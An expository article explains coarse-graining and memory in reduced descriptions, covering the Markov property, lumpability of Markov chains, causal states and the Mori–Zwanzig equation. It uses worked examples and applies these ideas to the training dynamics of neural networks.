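# Coarse-graining and memory: when a reduced description of a system, or of a trained neural network, needs the past

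## States, summaries and what it means to need the past

Coarse-graining means replacing a complete description of a system with a simpler one that ignores most of the detail. Physicists do it when they describe a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature and leave out the positions and speeds of its molecules. The simpler description is easier to work with, but predicting how it will change may require knowing its past as well as its present, which the complete description does not require.

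The same issue arises for artificial neural networks. Nobody can make sense of a network's billions of raw numbers, so researchers describe it by its outputs, or by patterns and mechanisms they find inside it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a science of AI has to study how networks develop during training, because a finished model is only a snapshot of that development. Whether the mathematics of coarse-graining supports a claim like that depends heavily on what "needing the past" means, and people use the phrase in several ways.

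### The thrown ball

Someone photographs a ball in mid-air, two metres above the ground. Where will it be a tenth of a second later? The photograph does not settle the matter, since a rising ball and a falling ball look the same in a sharp picture. An earlier photograph does. Suppose someone took one a tenth of a second before. If it shows the ball at 1.9 metres, the ball is on its way up and will next be at about 2.0 metres. If it shows the ball at 2.1 metres, the next height is about 1.8. For pictures a time Δ apart, and ignoring air resistance, the rule is

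h(next) = 2h(now) − h(before) − gΔ²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. One earlier picture is enough; a whole album would add nothing.

Now suppose the photographer also measures the ball's upward velocity v with a radar gun. Then h(next) = h(now) + vΔ − ½gΔ², and the earlier picture adds nothing to the prediction. Height and velocity together are the ball's full state, which means everything about the system now that affects its future.

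A process has the Markov property, which takes its name from the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, when the past adds nothing to the prediction of the future given the present state. In symbols, with Xₜ for the state at time t and the vertical bar read as "given",

P(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ, Xₜ₋₁, Xₜ₋₂, …) = P(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ).

The definition uses probabilities because the present may determine only the odds of what comes next. It applies to a choice of variables, so whether the ball "is Markov" depends on which variables one tracks. Height and velocity together satisfy the definition, but height alone does not. The list of variables must stay the same size over time, because otherwise the "state" could include the entire past and every process would satisfy the definition.

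The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this relation screening off. A screens off B from C when B gives no further information about C once A is known, so that P(C | A and B) = P(C | A). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* gives the standard example. A falling barometer is a good sign of a coming storm, but the atmospheric pressure screens off the barometer reading from the storm, because someone who already knows that the pressure has dropped learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer. Similarly, the ball's height and velocity now screen off the earlier photograph from the later one. Shalizi and Moore's *What Is a Macrostate?* explicitly connects screening off to the Markov property, which is the same relation applied to time, where the present screens off the past from the future.

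According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), we should generally expect a variable that screens off a correlation to stop doing so when it is coarsened. The philosopher Wesley Salmon imagined a pool shot in which, if the cue ball sends the eight ball into one corner pocket, the cue ball itself rebounds into the other. The two outcomes are still correlated if we know only that the balls collided, but not if we know the exact angle of the collision, because the angle determines both.

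### Coarse-graining and closed descriptions

A coarse-graining is a rule f that assigns each full state X one value Z = f(X) in a simpler description, with many full states sharing the same value. For the ball, f keeps the height and drops the velocity. The variables f keeps make up the reduced description, and those it drops are hidden variables. Since X determines Z, the reduced description contains no information about the present that the full state lacks.

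A reduced description is closed when its present value is enough to predict its own future. Many useful descriptions are at least approximately closed. Shalizi and Moore give the example of pressure, volume and temperature for an ideal gas near equilibrium. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) give the example of a computer running the command c = a + b, where the value of c depends on the values of a and b but not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors. The ball's height is not closed. It has memory, meaning that its future depends on its past values even given its present one.

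*Stochastic thermodynamics under coarse-graining* (2011) shows by calculation how closure fails. A system hops at random between detailed states, which are sorted into groups. The rate at which it leaves a group is the average of the exit rates from the detailed states inside, weighted by the probability of finding the system in each. In a made-up example, a group contains two detailed states, and the system leaves the group at a rate of 10 per second from one and 1 per second from the other. If the two states are equally likely, the group's exit rate is 5.5 per second. If the system is nine times as likely to be in the slow one, the rate is 1.9. Knowing the current group doesn't tell an observer which mixture of states applies, but knowing how long the system has been there or where it came from may, so predicting the exit can require the past. For some groupings the mixture makes no difference,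 and Markov chains have an exact condition for when this holds.

"Closed" has two senses that can be confused. Rosas and colleagues call a macroscopic process informationally closed when its past and present predict its future as well as the microscopic history would. The ball's height is closed in this sense, since two photographs reveal the velocity. The stricter sense requires the present value alone to be enough for prediction, and only this sense rules out memory.

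When the current values of an observer's variables aren't enough to predict their future values, the observer can either find the missing variable and add it, as the radar gun does, or keep some of the past. Shalizi and Moore think that good macroscopic variables in physics are what one has when this process of adding variables stops. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, kept some of the past instead. A single screen of a game like Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is going, so, as *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) recounts, DQN used the last four screens as its description of the game. Four were enough for those games. In a version of Pong that flickers, a player has to combine information from more screens to work out where the ball is and where it is going.

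### Training as a dynamical system

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Training means adjusting them. The trainer picks a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on some data, and a computer works out the gradient: how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In its plainest form this gradient step is

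θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α∇L(θₜ)

where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and α for the step size. A training run repeats the step many times, usually on a small batch of examples each time. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from some point along the way.

A neural network in training is a dynamical system in the ordinary sense, with a state and a rule that turns each state into the next. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) treats the weights as the detailed states, the learning algorithm as the law of motion, and the training data as the environment.

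For the equation above, with one fixed dataset, the weights are the full state. More generally, according to *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022), the weights form a Markov chain as long as neither the data source nor the algorithm keeps a state of its own that depends on earlier weights. In practice, the weights alone are usually not the full state, because most optimizers (the procedures that turn gradients into steps) keep running averages of past gradients, and because the next batch depends on how far the run has got through its data.

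The comparison with the ball is almost literal for gradient descent with momentum, a common optimizer. Each step follows a "velocity" that blends the newest gradient with older ones. Two runs can therefore reach the same weights with different velocities and diverge on the next step, like two balls at the same height moving at different velocities. As with the ball, the solution is to include velocity in the state. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) recovers a Markov chain by tracking weights and velocities together, and does the same for Adam, another widely used optimizer, by tracking its extra variables. This sort of memory can be short. If the optimizer multiplies the old velocity by 0.9 at each step, a gradient loses half its influence in between six and seven steps, according to the formula used in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis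 and Pavlidis, 2026).

Whether training is memoryless depends on which variables the state includes. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis open their survey by saying that modern training "is not memoryless", while *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) states that gradient-based training is a Markov process. Both are right, because they define the state differently. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis measure memory relative to the current weights and the current batch, and they grant that it disappears, by construction, once the state also includes the optimizer's variables, the data order and any other stored quantities. *Proof-of-Learning* starts from a larger state and a fixed batching strategy. The full state of a training run is therefore the weights, the optimizer variables, the position in the data and schedule, and whatever else the particular procedure stores, such as normalization statistics and buffers of past experience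 for replay (*Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, 2026). A batch from a million steps ago still matters, but only through its effects on these quantities.

### Features and circuits

Researchers look for structure in a neural network's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce when it processes an input. A feature is a pattern in these activations that they take to represent something. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a pattern a feature only if its activity predicts the presence of some concept and it is causally relevant to that concept. They give the example of refusal in some language models, where pushing the activations in a particular direction makes the model refuse a request and pushing them in the opposite direction makes it comply.

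A circuit is a set of components and connections said to carry out one task. The best-known circuit in language models uses a pair of attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in a text to another. One head records, at each word, which word came before it. The other, called the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the odds of the word that followed it. If "Mrs Dalloway" has already appeared in the text, the circuit helps the model continue the next "Mrs" with "Dalloway".

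Descriptions like these are coarse-grainings of the weights. A huge number of weight settings give a network a refusal direction of the same strength, measured on a fixed set of prompts, but these settings may differ in other ways that affect later training.

### What "needing history" can mean

Needing the past can mean that the past helps predict how a description will change under further training, such as whether a network's refusal direction will weaken over another thousand steps. This is the question of closure and memory applied to features. Hofmann and Mäder (2026) study a version of it in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, which compares recorded history with measurements of the current checkpoint as predictors of how a network will learn. They observe that if the weights and optimizer state store the whole effect of the past, prediction needs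 no memory beyond them. A researcher who has only a few summary measurements may still need the history, because those measurements may not capture the whole effect.

Once training stops, the weights are fixed, and together with the input they determine the network's output, or the probability of each possible output. The input includes any earlier part of the conversation. The optimizer variables no longer matter, because no further training step will use them. Anyone who has the weights can find out what the network does by running it, without knowing how it was trained. Someone who has only a list of features may still learn something from the training history, because it gives indirect evidence about weights the list does not describe.

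A complete present state can make the past useless for predicting what a network will do, but the past is still just as relevant to explaining why the network is the way it is. Biderman and colleagues contrast asking why a model did X on a given input with asking "why did the model develop this behavior?", and they regard the second question as more scientific. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example of a cause that is screened off in this way. Someone catches HIV through unprotected sex and later develops AIDS. Among people who already have HIV, the route of infection makes no difference to the chance of AIDS, but the unprotected sex was still a cause, acting through the infection.

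These questions can have opposite answers for the same object. We don't need an earlier photograph of a ball lying still on a lawn to predict that it will stay there, but we can't tell how it got there from its present state alone.

### Reduced history and training record

Someone who needs the past still has to say whether they mean the reduced history or the training record. The reduced history consists of earlier values of the reduced description, such as earlier photographs of the ball or the strength of a network's refusal direction at each of the last twenty checkpoints. The training record lists the network's initial weights, the data it was trained on, the order of that data and the training settings. For the ball, the equivalent is a note of where the thrower stood and how hard they threw.

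With a complete record of the training, the original code and exactly reproducible computation, one could rerun the training and recover the full state, including the hidden variables. This takes a lot of compute, and Sevetlidis and Pavlidis point out that common software does not repeat calculations exactly, which is one reason they want developers to log fingerprints of the data order and checksums of the optimizer's variables. A series of feature measurements isn't enough to rerun the training, and it can distinguish between possible values of the hidden variables only if they would have produced different measurements. But anyone with the old checkpoints can compute the series, even if the record is lost.

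Studies often mix these two kinds of past. In Hofmann and Mäder's main experiment, the history models read one entry for every 100 training updates. Each entry contained the task the network was learning during those updates, which belongs to the training record, and the loss at the start and end of them, which belongs to the reduced history. If those models had predicted better than the current checkpoint did, the gain alone would not have shown which kind of past was responsible.

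## When a grouped Markov chain stays Markov

If all the detailed states in a group had the same exit rate, someone who sees only the group wouldn't need to know which state the system is in. John Kemeny and J. Laurie Snell turned this idea into an exact condition for Markov chains in their textbook *Finite Markov Chains*.

### The Kemeny–Snell condition

A Markov chain here is a system that moves between a finite number of states in steps, with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. Write p(i→j) for the probability of moving from state i to state j. Someone sorts the states into groups and from then on records only the group. Nilsson Jacobi and Görnerup (2007), in *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains*, state the condition for the groups to form a Markov chain too: for any two groups K and L, the total probability of moving into L must be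 the same from every state in K. In symbols,

Σ p(i→j), summed over all j in L, = p(K→L) for every state i in K.

This condition also has to hold when K and L are the same group. The states in K may still differ in which member of L they tend to go to.

Kemeny and Snell's own example is the weather in the Land of Oz, which Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2018), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, use as well:

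| Today | Sun tomorrow | Rain tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rain | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Snow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

A chain can be lumpable for one grouping and not for another. If we group rain and snow as bad weather, the chance of sun tomorrow is 1/4 after either one, so the condition holds, and sun and bad weather form a Markov chain. If we instead group sun and rain as "no snow", the condition fails, because the chance of snow tomorrow is 1/2 after sun but only 1/4 after rain.

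To see why the condition is sufficient, suppose we know every group the chain has visited so far, and the current group is K. This record may make some states in K more likely than others, so let qᵢ be the probability, given the record, that the current state is i. Since the full chain is Markov, the probability that the next group is L is the sum over i of qᵢ times the total probability of moving from i into L. Under the condition, that total is p(K→L) for every state i in K, and the qᵢ add up to 1, so the sum is p(K→L). This doesn't depend on the qᵢ, so the earlier groups don't affect the probability of the next one.

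The condition is also necessary if the grouped description has to work for every starting distribution. Suppose two states in K move into L with probabilities 0.2 and 0.7. A table of group-to-group probabilities has only one entry for moving from K to L, so the same table can't be right for both starting states.

Geiger (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains*, notes that for any given grouping the lumpable chains are a null set. A chain with randomly chosen probabilities therefore has probability zero of being lumpable, because the condition requires some of those probabilities to be exactly equal. But the probabilities in real systems are not random, and many systems have structure that produces these equalities.

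### Strong and weak lumpability

A chain is strongly lumpable for a grouping if the groups form a Markov chain, with the same transition probabilities, for every starting distribution. It is weakly lumpable if they form a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution. The Kemeny–Snell condition tests for strong lumpability. *Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups* (Crane, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with card shuffles. The full state is the order of a small deck, and the reduced description is the top card, which is all a player sees after each shuffle.

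In a random-to-top shuffle, the dealer picks a card at random from the deck and puts it on top. With four cards, each has a 1/4 chance of being the next top card, whatever the order of the deck. The chain is therefore strongly lumpable when deck orders are grouped by their top card, and remembering earlier top cards doesn't help a player predict the next one.

In the reverse procedure, a top-to-random shuffle, the dealer takes the top card and puts it back in a random position. With probability 3/4 it goes below the top, and the second card becomes the top card. The odds for the next top card therefore depend on which card is second, so the Kemeny–Snell condition fails. But if the deck starts in a completely random order, the top cards still form a Markov chain, because the cards the player has seen so far give no information about the order of the cards underneath, and each of those is equally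 likely to be second.

If the player knows the starting order, memory does help. Say the deck starts as queen, jack, ace, king from the top, and the jack is on top now. If only the queen and the jack have been on top, the dealer has not moved the ace or the king, so the king is still below the ace and can't be the next top card. If the ace has also been on top, the dealer may have put it back below the king, so the king could come next.

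Sometimes much less randomness is enough. Crane and colleagues construct a shuffle of four cards that either leaves the deck alone or sends the top card to the bottom, and never brings the second card to the top. The top cards form a Markov chain if the dealer first flips a coin to decide whether to swap the middle two cards, but not without that flip. Without it, a player who starts from queen, jack, ace, king and sees the queen stay on top twice knows that the deck hasn't changed, so the jack can't be next.

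In weak lumpability, the hidden variables still affect what happens next, but the starting distribution mixes them so that the reduced history gives no useful information about them. *Finite Markov Chains* also contains a theorem that narrows the search for such starting distributions. *Non-Markovianity and negative entropy production rates* (2018) explains that the theorem applies to regular chains, which can get from any state to any other in some fixed number of steps. If such a chain is weakly lumpable from at least one starting distribution, it is weakly lumpable from its long-run distribution.

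### Symmetry

Symmetry can give all the states in a group exactly the same probability of moving into any given group. In the Land of Oz, exchanging the labels "rain" and "snow" leaves the table of probabilities unchanged, so rain leads to sun exactly as often as snow does. More generally, some relabellings keep each state in its own group and leave all the transition probabilities unchanged. If such relabellings can turn any state in a group into any other state in that group, the chain is strongly lumpable. This is because a relabelling that turns i into j preserves the transition probabilities and keeps the states of each group L inside L, so the probability of moving from i into L equals the probability of moving from j into L.

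Atay and colleagues apply this to a model of opinions. Each of 100 people holds one of two opinions, and at each step one person meets another and usually copies their opinion, but sometimes adopts the opposite one. The full state lists all 100 opinions and has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values. If every pair is equally likely to meet, it doesn't matter who holds which opinion, so the number of people who hold the first opinion is a Markov chain with only 101 possible values.

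Suppose the 100 people live in two communities of 50 and mostly meet others from their own community. Exchanging two people from different communities now makes a difference, and the total is no longer lumpable. A total of 50 could mean that opinion is evenly split in both communities, or that everyone in one community holds the first opinion and no one in the other does. In the second case most meetings are between people who already agree, so the total changes more slowly. Its recent changes therefore help show which case applies, so the total has memory. Atay and colleagues calculate this memory and find that it vanishes when people are equally likely to meet someone from either community. Tracking the two communities separately, which takes 51 × 51 = 2,601 states, also restores the Markov property.

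Researchers still use symmetry to find lumpable groupings. *Strong aggregation of the Markov chains associated with matching models* (2026) does this for models that pair up compatible items. The weights of neural networks also have symmetries. But a grouping can be lumpable without symmetry. Nilsson Jacobi and Görnerup give a three-state chain in which states 1 and 2 move to state 3 with the same probability but otherwise behave differently. Swapping states 1 and 2 would change the chain, but grouping them still gives a Markov chain.

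Trying every grouping is impractical for all but small chains, since even ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways. Nilsson Jacobi and Görnerup's method uses the chain's eigenvectors. An eigenvector assigns a number to each state so that the expected number after the next step is always the same multiple of the current one. A grouping into k groups is lumpable if k independent eigenvectors each have the same number for all states within a group. For the weather in Oz, one eigenvector is 4 for sun and −1 for both rain and snow, with a multiple of −1/4, and another is 1 for every state. Both have the same number for rain and snow, so grouping those two states and leaving sun on its own is lumpable.

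### A failure with numbers

Suppose a chain has three states, a, b and c. It always moves from c to a and from a to b. From b, it stays or moves to c, with probability 1/2 each. If we group a and b as A and relabel c as B, the Kemeny–Snell condition fails, because the chance of moving to B is 0 from a and 1/2 from b.

In the long run the chain spends a quarter of its time in a, half in b and a quarter in c. Someone who sees only that the current symbol is A should therefore think that the state is b with probability 2/3, and that B comes next with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. But the previous symbol settles which state the chain is in:

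| Last two symbols | Hidden state now | Share of the time | Chance of B next |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A | a | 1/4 | 0 |
| A, A | b | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A, B | c | 1/4 | 0 |

How much memory is this? A standard measure is conditional mutual information, which is the amount by which the past reduces our uncertainty about the next symbol once we already know the present one. It uses Shannon entropy as the measure of uncertainty. If an event has probability p, the uncertainty about whether it will happen is

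h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. If we know only the present symbol, our uncertainty about the next one is h(1/3) = 0.918 bits at A, where the chain spends 3/4 of its time, and 0 at B. The average is 0.689 bits. If we also know the previous symbol, the uncertainty is 1 bit after A, A, which is half the time, and 0 otherwise, so the average is 0.5. With Z for the observed symbol and H for average uncertainty,

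I(Zₜ₊₁; Zₜ₋₁ | Zₜ) = H(Zₜ₊₁ | Zₜ) − H(Zₜ₊₁ | Zₜ, Zₜ₋₁) = 0.689 − 0.5 ≈ 0.19 bits per step.

This quantity is zero exactly when the previous symbol adds nothing to the prediction once the present symbol is known. It is an average, and the benefit depends on which symbols were observed. When A follows B, knowing the previous symbol removes all uncertainty about the next one. When A follows A, it slightly increases the uncertainty, from 0.918 bits to 1, because the observer now knows that the chain is in the state from which either symbol can come next. When the present symbol is B, the past doesn't improve the prediction.

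### How much of the past is enough

In the three-state chain, one extra symbol reveals the hidden state, so earlier symbols would add nothing. A process has Markov order R if the last R symbols, and no fewer, make everything before them irrelevant to predicting the future. *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (2010) expresses this condition as zero conditional mutual information between the earlier past and the future, given those R symbols. An ordinary Markov chain has order 1, while the sequence of A and B symbols above has order 2, as does the height of the ball in flight. For quantities that change continuously, physicists use a function called the memory kernel to describe how the influence of the past is spread over time.

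A small change to the three-state chain makes every fixed amount of past insufficient. If b goes to a or c, instead of staying at b or going to c, the chain passes through a, b, a, b and so on until it leaves from b, so the As always come in runs of even length. The standard example is the even process, in which 1s come only in runs of even length, with 0s between them. Travers and Crutchfield (2011), in *Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines*, describe a machine with two hidden states that produces it. If we call the states "even" and "odd", then in "even" the machine produces a 0 with probability p and stays there, or produces a 1 and moves to "odd". In "odd" it always produces a 1 and returns to "even".

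An observer who sees a 0 knows that the machine is in "even" and can track its state from then on by counting 1s. But an observer who keeps only the last ten symbols, all of them 1s, can't tell which state the machine is in. If a 0 came just before them, the machine is in "even" and another 0 may come next. If a 0 and then a 1 came before them, the machine is in "odd" and a 0 is impossible. The same argument works for any finite number of symbols, so the even process has infinite Markov order even though it has only two hidden states.

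*Many Roads to Synchrony* (2010) surveys 1,132,613 machines that have six hidden states, produce 0s and 1s, and let an observer eventually work out the hidden state exactly. About 98% of them have infinite Markov order. So even when a system has very few hidden states, we should usually expect that no fixed length of record is always long enough.

This is less of a problem in practice than it sounds, because records that leave the observer in doubt quickly become rare as they get longer. In the even process with p = 1/2, the chance that a stretch of twenty symbols contains no 0 is 1 in 1,024, so someone who keeps the last twenty symbols will almost always know the hidden state. *Many Roads to Synchrony* similarly reports that observers of its machines typically work out the hidden state exponentially fast, despite the infinite order.

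### Causal states

The observer of the even process needs to remember only whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd, which takes one bit to store and is easy to update. Causal states generalize this idea. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future of any length. Rosas and colleagues describe causal states as the coarsest grouping of pasts that loses no predictive information.

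The even process has two causal states, one for an even number of 1s since the last 0 and one for an odd number. (A past with no 0 fits neither, but has probability zero.) The three causal states of the three-state chain are the pasts that end in B then A, those that end in A then A, and those that end in B. These match the hidden states a, b and c exactly.

Causal states always have the Markov property, however complicated the memory of the original process is. Two pasts are in the same causal state when every possible future has the same probability after either one. Suppose the same symbol x follows two such pasts. The probability of a later future given x is the probability of x followed by that future, divided by the probability of x. Both of these probabilities are the same for the two pasts, so the pasts extended by x are also in the same causal state. The current causal state and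 the next symbol therefore determine the next causal state. Since the current causal state also determines the probabilities of the next symbol, the probabilities of the next causal state depend only on the current one.

This restores the Markov property by changing the description. A causal state is a function of the reduced description's past, so someone can't identify it from the current symbol alone without having watched the system or having a record of it. Rosas and colleagues caution that if we observe only part of a system, its causal states are our best predictors of its future but, despite their name, may not be the real causes.

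The list of causal states can also be infinite. Rosas and colleagues describe a type of three-state chain in which this happens, illustrated here with made-up numbers. From state a or b, the chain goes to a, b or c with probability 1/3 each. From c, it goes to a or stays at c with probability 1/2 each. An observer sees A when the chain is in a, and B when it is in b or c. After an A followed by one B, the chain is equally likely to be in b or c, and the chance of A next is 5/12, or about 0.417. After two Bs it is 0.452, and after three it is 0.471. The longer the run of Bs, the more likely it is that the chain is in c, so the chance of A rises towards 1/2 without reaching it. To predict exactly, the observer has to count the Bs since the last A, and each count is a separate causal state. The original chain has only two causal states, since a and b have identical futures, so grouping b and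 c takes the smallest exact predictor from two states to infinitely many. An observer who stopped counting at ten would still predict almost as accurately.

### What the past can't recover

Causal states get everything out of the reduced history that it contains. But the full history determines the reduced one and may contain more, so predictions from it are always at least as good. Rosas and colleagues write this as

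I(past of Z; future of Z) ≤ I(past of X; future of Z)

where X is the full description, Z is the reduced one, and I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. Both pasts include the present. Informational closure means that the two sides are equal for futures of every length.

When X is a Markov chain, its present state is as good as its whole history. Atay and colleagues show that the advantage of knowing that state, over knowing only the present value of Z, then splits exactly into two parts:

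I(Zₜ₊₁; Xₜ | Zₜ) = I(Zₜ₊₁; earlier Z | Zₜ) + I(Zₜ₊₁; Xₜ | Zₜ and earlier Z).

The first term on the right is the memory, which is the missing detail that the reduced history can recover. The second term is the detail that the reduced history cannot recover, however long it is. The memory of a reduced description can therefore never exceed the advantage of knowing the full state.

The full state can determine the next observation even when past observations give no information about it. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin at every step but announces each result one step late. The full state consists of the result just announced and the one to be announced next. The audience hears only the announcements, which are independent coin tosses, so remembering them doesn't help predict the next one. But anyone who knew the full state could predict it with certainty. Rosas and colleagues give a four-state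 Markov chain that works this way. It is weakly lumpable, because the announcements have no memory when the chain starts from a uniform distribution, but it isn't informationally closed.

Another of their four-state chains needs only a short memory once its states are grouped. States 1 and 2 form group A, and states 3 and 4 form group B. The chain never moves to B from state 1, but does so half the time from state 2. For an observer who sees only the groups, the chance of moving from A to B is 0.2 if the last two groups were A, A and 0.1 if they were B, A. Looking further back adds nothing, and the observer never learns which state the chain is in.

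In bits per step, and with each chain in its long-run distribution, the examples compare as follows:

| Reduced description | Advantage of knowing the full state | Recovered by the reduced history | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice or bad weather in Oz | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-state chain, A or B | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Four-state chain, A or B | 0.19 | 0.005 | 0.18 |
| Coin tosses announced late | 1 | 0 | 1 |

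In both the three-state and four-state chains, knowing the full state adds about 0.19 bits of predictive information. The reduced history recovers all of this in the three-state chain and almost none of it in the four-state chain. So even when a reduced description has memory, a longer record may not replace the missing variables. The late coin tosses show that a description without memory can still omit information that would make prediction perfect.

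The table also shows how informational closure relates to lumpability. For a chain that has settled into a unique long-run distribution and doesn't cycle, weak lumpability means the memory is zero, informational closure means nothing is out of reach, and strong lumpability requires both. Rosas and colleagues prove that strong lumpability implies informational closure, and that any reduced description that is both informationally closed and Markov must come from a strongly lumpable grouping. If the full description isn't Markov, they apply the same test to its causal states, which are always Markov.

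Atay and colleagues use "informationally closed" in the stricter sense, which requires the present value of Z to be enough by itself. The three-state chain's A and B meet Rosas and colleagues' definition but not this one.

Rosas and colleagues define two further kinds of closure. For causal closure, they sort the full histories of the system by the future they predict for Z, and sort the histories of Z in the same way. Z is causally closed if the two sortings give matching states, so that Z's own past reveals every distinction that affects its future. They prove that this is equivalent to informational closure, even though informational closure requires only equally good prediction.

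Computational closure is weaker than informational closure, at least when Z depends only on the present full state. It requires the causal state of the full system to determine the causal state of Z. The late coin tosses meet this requirement trivially, because independent tosses have only one causal state. The chain whose observer has to count Bs doesn't, because the full chain's two causal states can't determine Z's infinitely many. Informational closure corresponds to strong lumpability of the full system's causal states, and computational closure to weak lumpability. Rosas and colleagues conclude that informational closure is more robust, because computational closure can fail when the system is away from its long-run distribution.

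## How hidden variables become memory: the Mori–Zwanzig equation

When a system changes continuously, we can write its memory as a term in an equation. We get this term by solving for the hidden variables and substituting the solution into the equation for the visible ones. With only two variables, this takes a few lines.

### One visible variable and one hidden

Suppose two quantities, x and y, change at the rates

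x′ = −x + y

y′ = x − 2y

where a prime means "rate of change". Each quantity shrinks on its own and raises the other. The full state is the pair (x, y), but an observer measures only x.

The value of x alone doesn't determine how x will change. If x is 1 and y is 0, x starts to fall at a rate of 1. If x and y are both 1, the initial rate of change of x is 0. One unit of time later, x is 0.51 in the first case and 0.79 in the second.

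To get an equation for x alone, we first solve the second equation for y, treating x as a known function of time. Whatever y was at the start shrinks by the factor e^(−2t). Meanwhile x keeps adding to y, and each addition shrinks at the same rate from the moment it arrives. So

y(t) = e^(−2t) y(0) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−2(t−s)) x(s) ds.

Differentiating this gives back y′ = x − 2y. Substituting it into the first equation gives

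x′(t) = −x(t) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−2(t−s)) x(s) ds + e^(−2t) y(0).

The first term on the right depends on the current value of x. The integral depends on all the values of x since the start, weighted by the function e^(−2(t−s)), which is the memory kernel. A value from half a time unit ago has 37% of the weight of the present one, and a value from two time units ago has less than 2%. The last term contains the unknown starting value of y.

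The equation has exactly the same solutions for x as the original pair, although y no longer appears as a variable. At the start, the integral is zero and the last term contains all of y's effect. After two time units, the last term has shrunk by 98% and the integral accounts for nearly all of y's effect. An observer who has watched x for that long can therefore work out y quite accurately without measuring it.

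Wang, Benner and Heiland (2026), in *Partial Observation of Linear Systems with the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism*, derive the same three terms for any linear system. If x stands for all the observed variables and y for all the hidden ones, we can write

x′ = A₁₁x + A₁₂y

y′ = A₂₁x + A₂₂y

where the A's are matrices of constants. The kernel for values of x from a time s ago is then

K(s) = A₁₂ e^(sA₂₂) A₂₁.

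The three factors, from right to left, describe how x affects the hidden variables, how that effect changes over a time s, and how it then acts back on x. If the hidden variables don't affect x, A₁₂ is zero, so the kernel and the last term vanish. The observed variables then form a closed system, like the groups of a strongly lumpable chain.

Past values of x can help predict its future even when the memory kernel is zero. Suppose y still affects x but x no longer affects y, so that y′ = −2y. The kernel is then zero, and the equation becomes x′ = −x + e^(−2t) y(0). Two readings of x determine y(0), which the present value alone does not.

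A kernel can also last forever. Wang and colleagues work through a mass on a spring whose position x is visible and whose velocity v is hidden. If ω sets how fast the mass oscillates, the equation for the position is

x′(t) = v(0) − ω² ∫₀ᵗ x(s) ds.

Every past position has the same weight, however old it is. Yet an observer who measures the present velocity needs none of them.

### The general identity

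In the 1960s the physicists Hazime Mori and Robert Zwanzig found an equation of this kind that also covers nonlinear systems. *Projection operators in statistical mechanics*, a teaching article from 2019, describes their method as one of the central tools of nonequilibrium physics. *Coarse-Grained Modelling Out of Equilibrium* (Schilling, 2021) explains that Zwanzig considered many copies of a system that start with the same values of the chosen variables but differ in their microscopic details. In general, those values later differ between the copies.

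The derivation uses an operation L, which takes any quantity that depends on the full state and returns its rate of change. In the example, Lx = −x + y and Ly = x − 2y. Applying e^(tL) to a quantity gives its value after a time t.

It also uses a projection P, which replaces any function of the full state with a function of the reduced variables alone. Applying P twice must give the same result as applying it once. One choice of P sets all the hidden variables to zero, which turns −x + y into −x. The complement, Q = 1 − P, gives the part that P removes, here y.

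Write Z for the reduced variable. Its rate of change at time t is e^(tL) LZ, and since P + Q = 1,

dZ/dt = e^(tL) PLZ + e^(tL) QLZ.

The first term depends only on the present value of Z. The second still involves the hidden variables, and we can split it with a piece of calculus. The derivative of e^((t−s)L) e^(sQL) with respect to s is −e^((t−s)L) PL e^(sQL), because L − QL = PL. Integrating from s = 0 to s = t gives

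e^(tL) = e^(tQL) + ∫₀ᵗ e^((t−s)L) PL e^(sQL) ds,

which physicists call the Dyson identity. If we apply both sides to QLZ and write F(s) for e^(sQL) QLZ, the equation for Z becomes

dZ/dt = e^(tL) PLZ + ∫₀ᵗ e^((t−s)L) PLF(s) ds + F(t).

This is the Mori–Zwanzig equation, also known as the generalized Langevin equation. The first term is the Markovian term. The integral is the memory term, because PLF(s) is a function of Z alone and e^((t−s)L) evaluates it at the value Z had at time t−s. The last term, F(t), is usually called the noise term.

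With the projection P that sets y to zero, the Markovian term PLx in the example is −x, and QLx is y. Applying QL to y gives −2y, so F(s) = e^(−2s) y. Applying L to F(s) gives e^(−2s) (x − 2y), and P reduces this to e^(−2s) x. The memory term is therefore the integral of e^(−2s) x(t−s), as before.

The "noise" F(t) is a deterministic function of the full initial state, and physicists treat it as random when they don't know that state. *Lecture 11*, a set of notes on the Mori–Zwanzig equation, cautions that this interpretation relies on the system being close to equilibrium.

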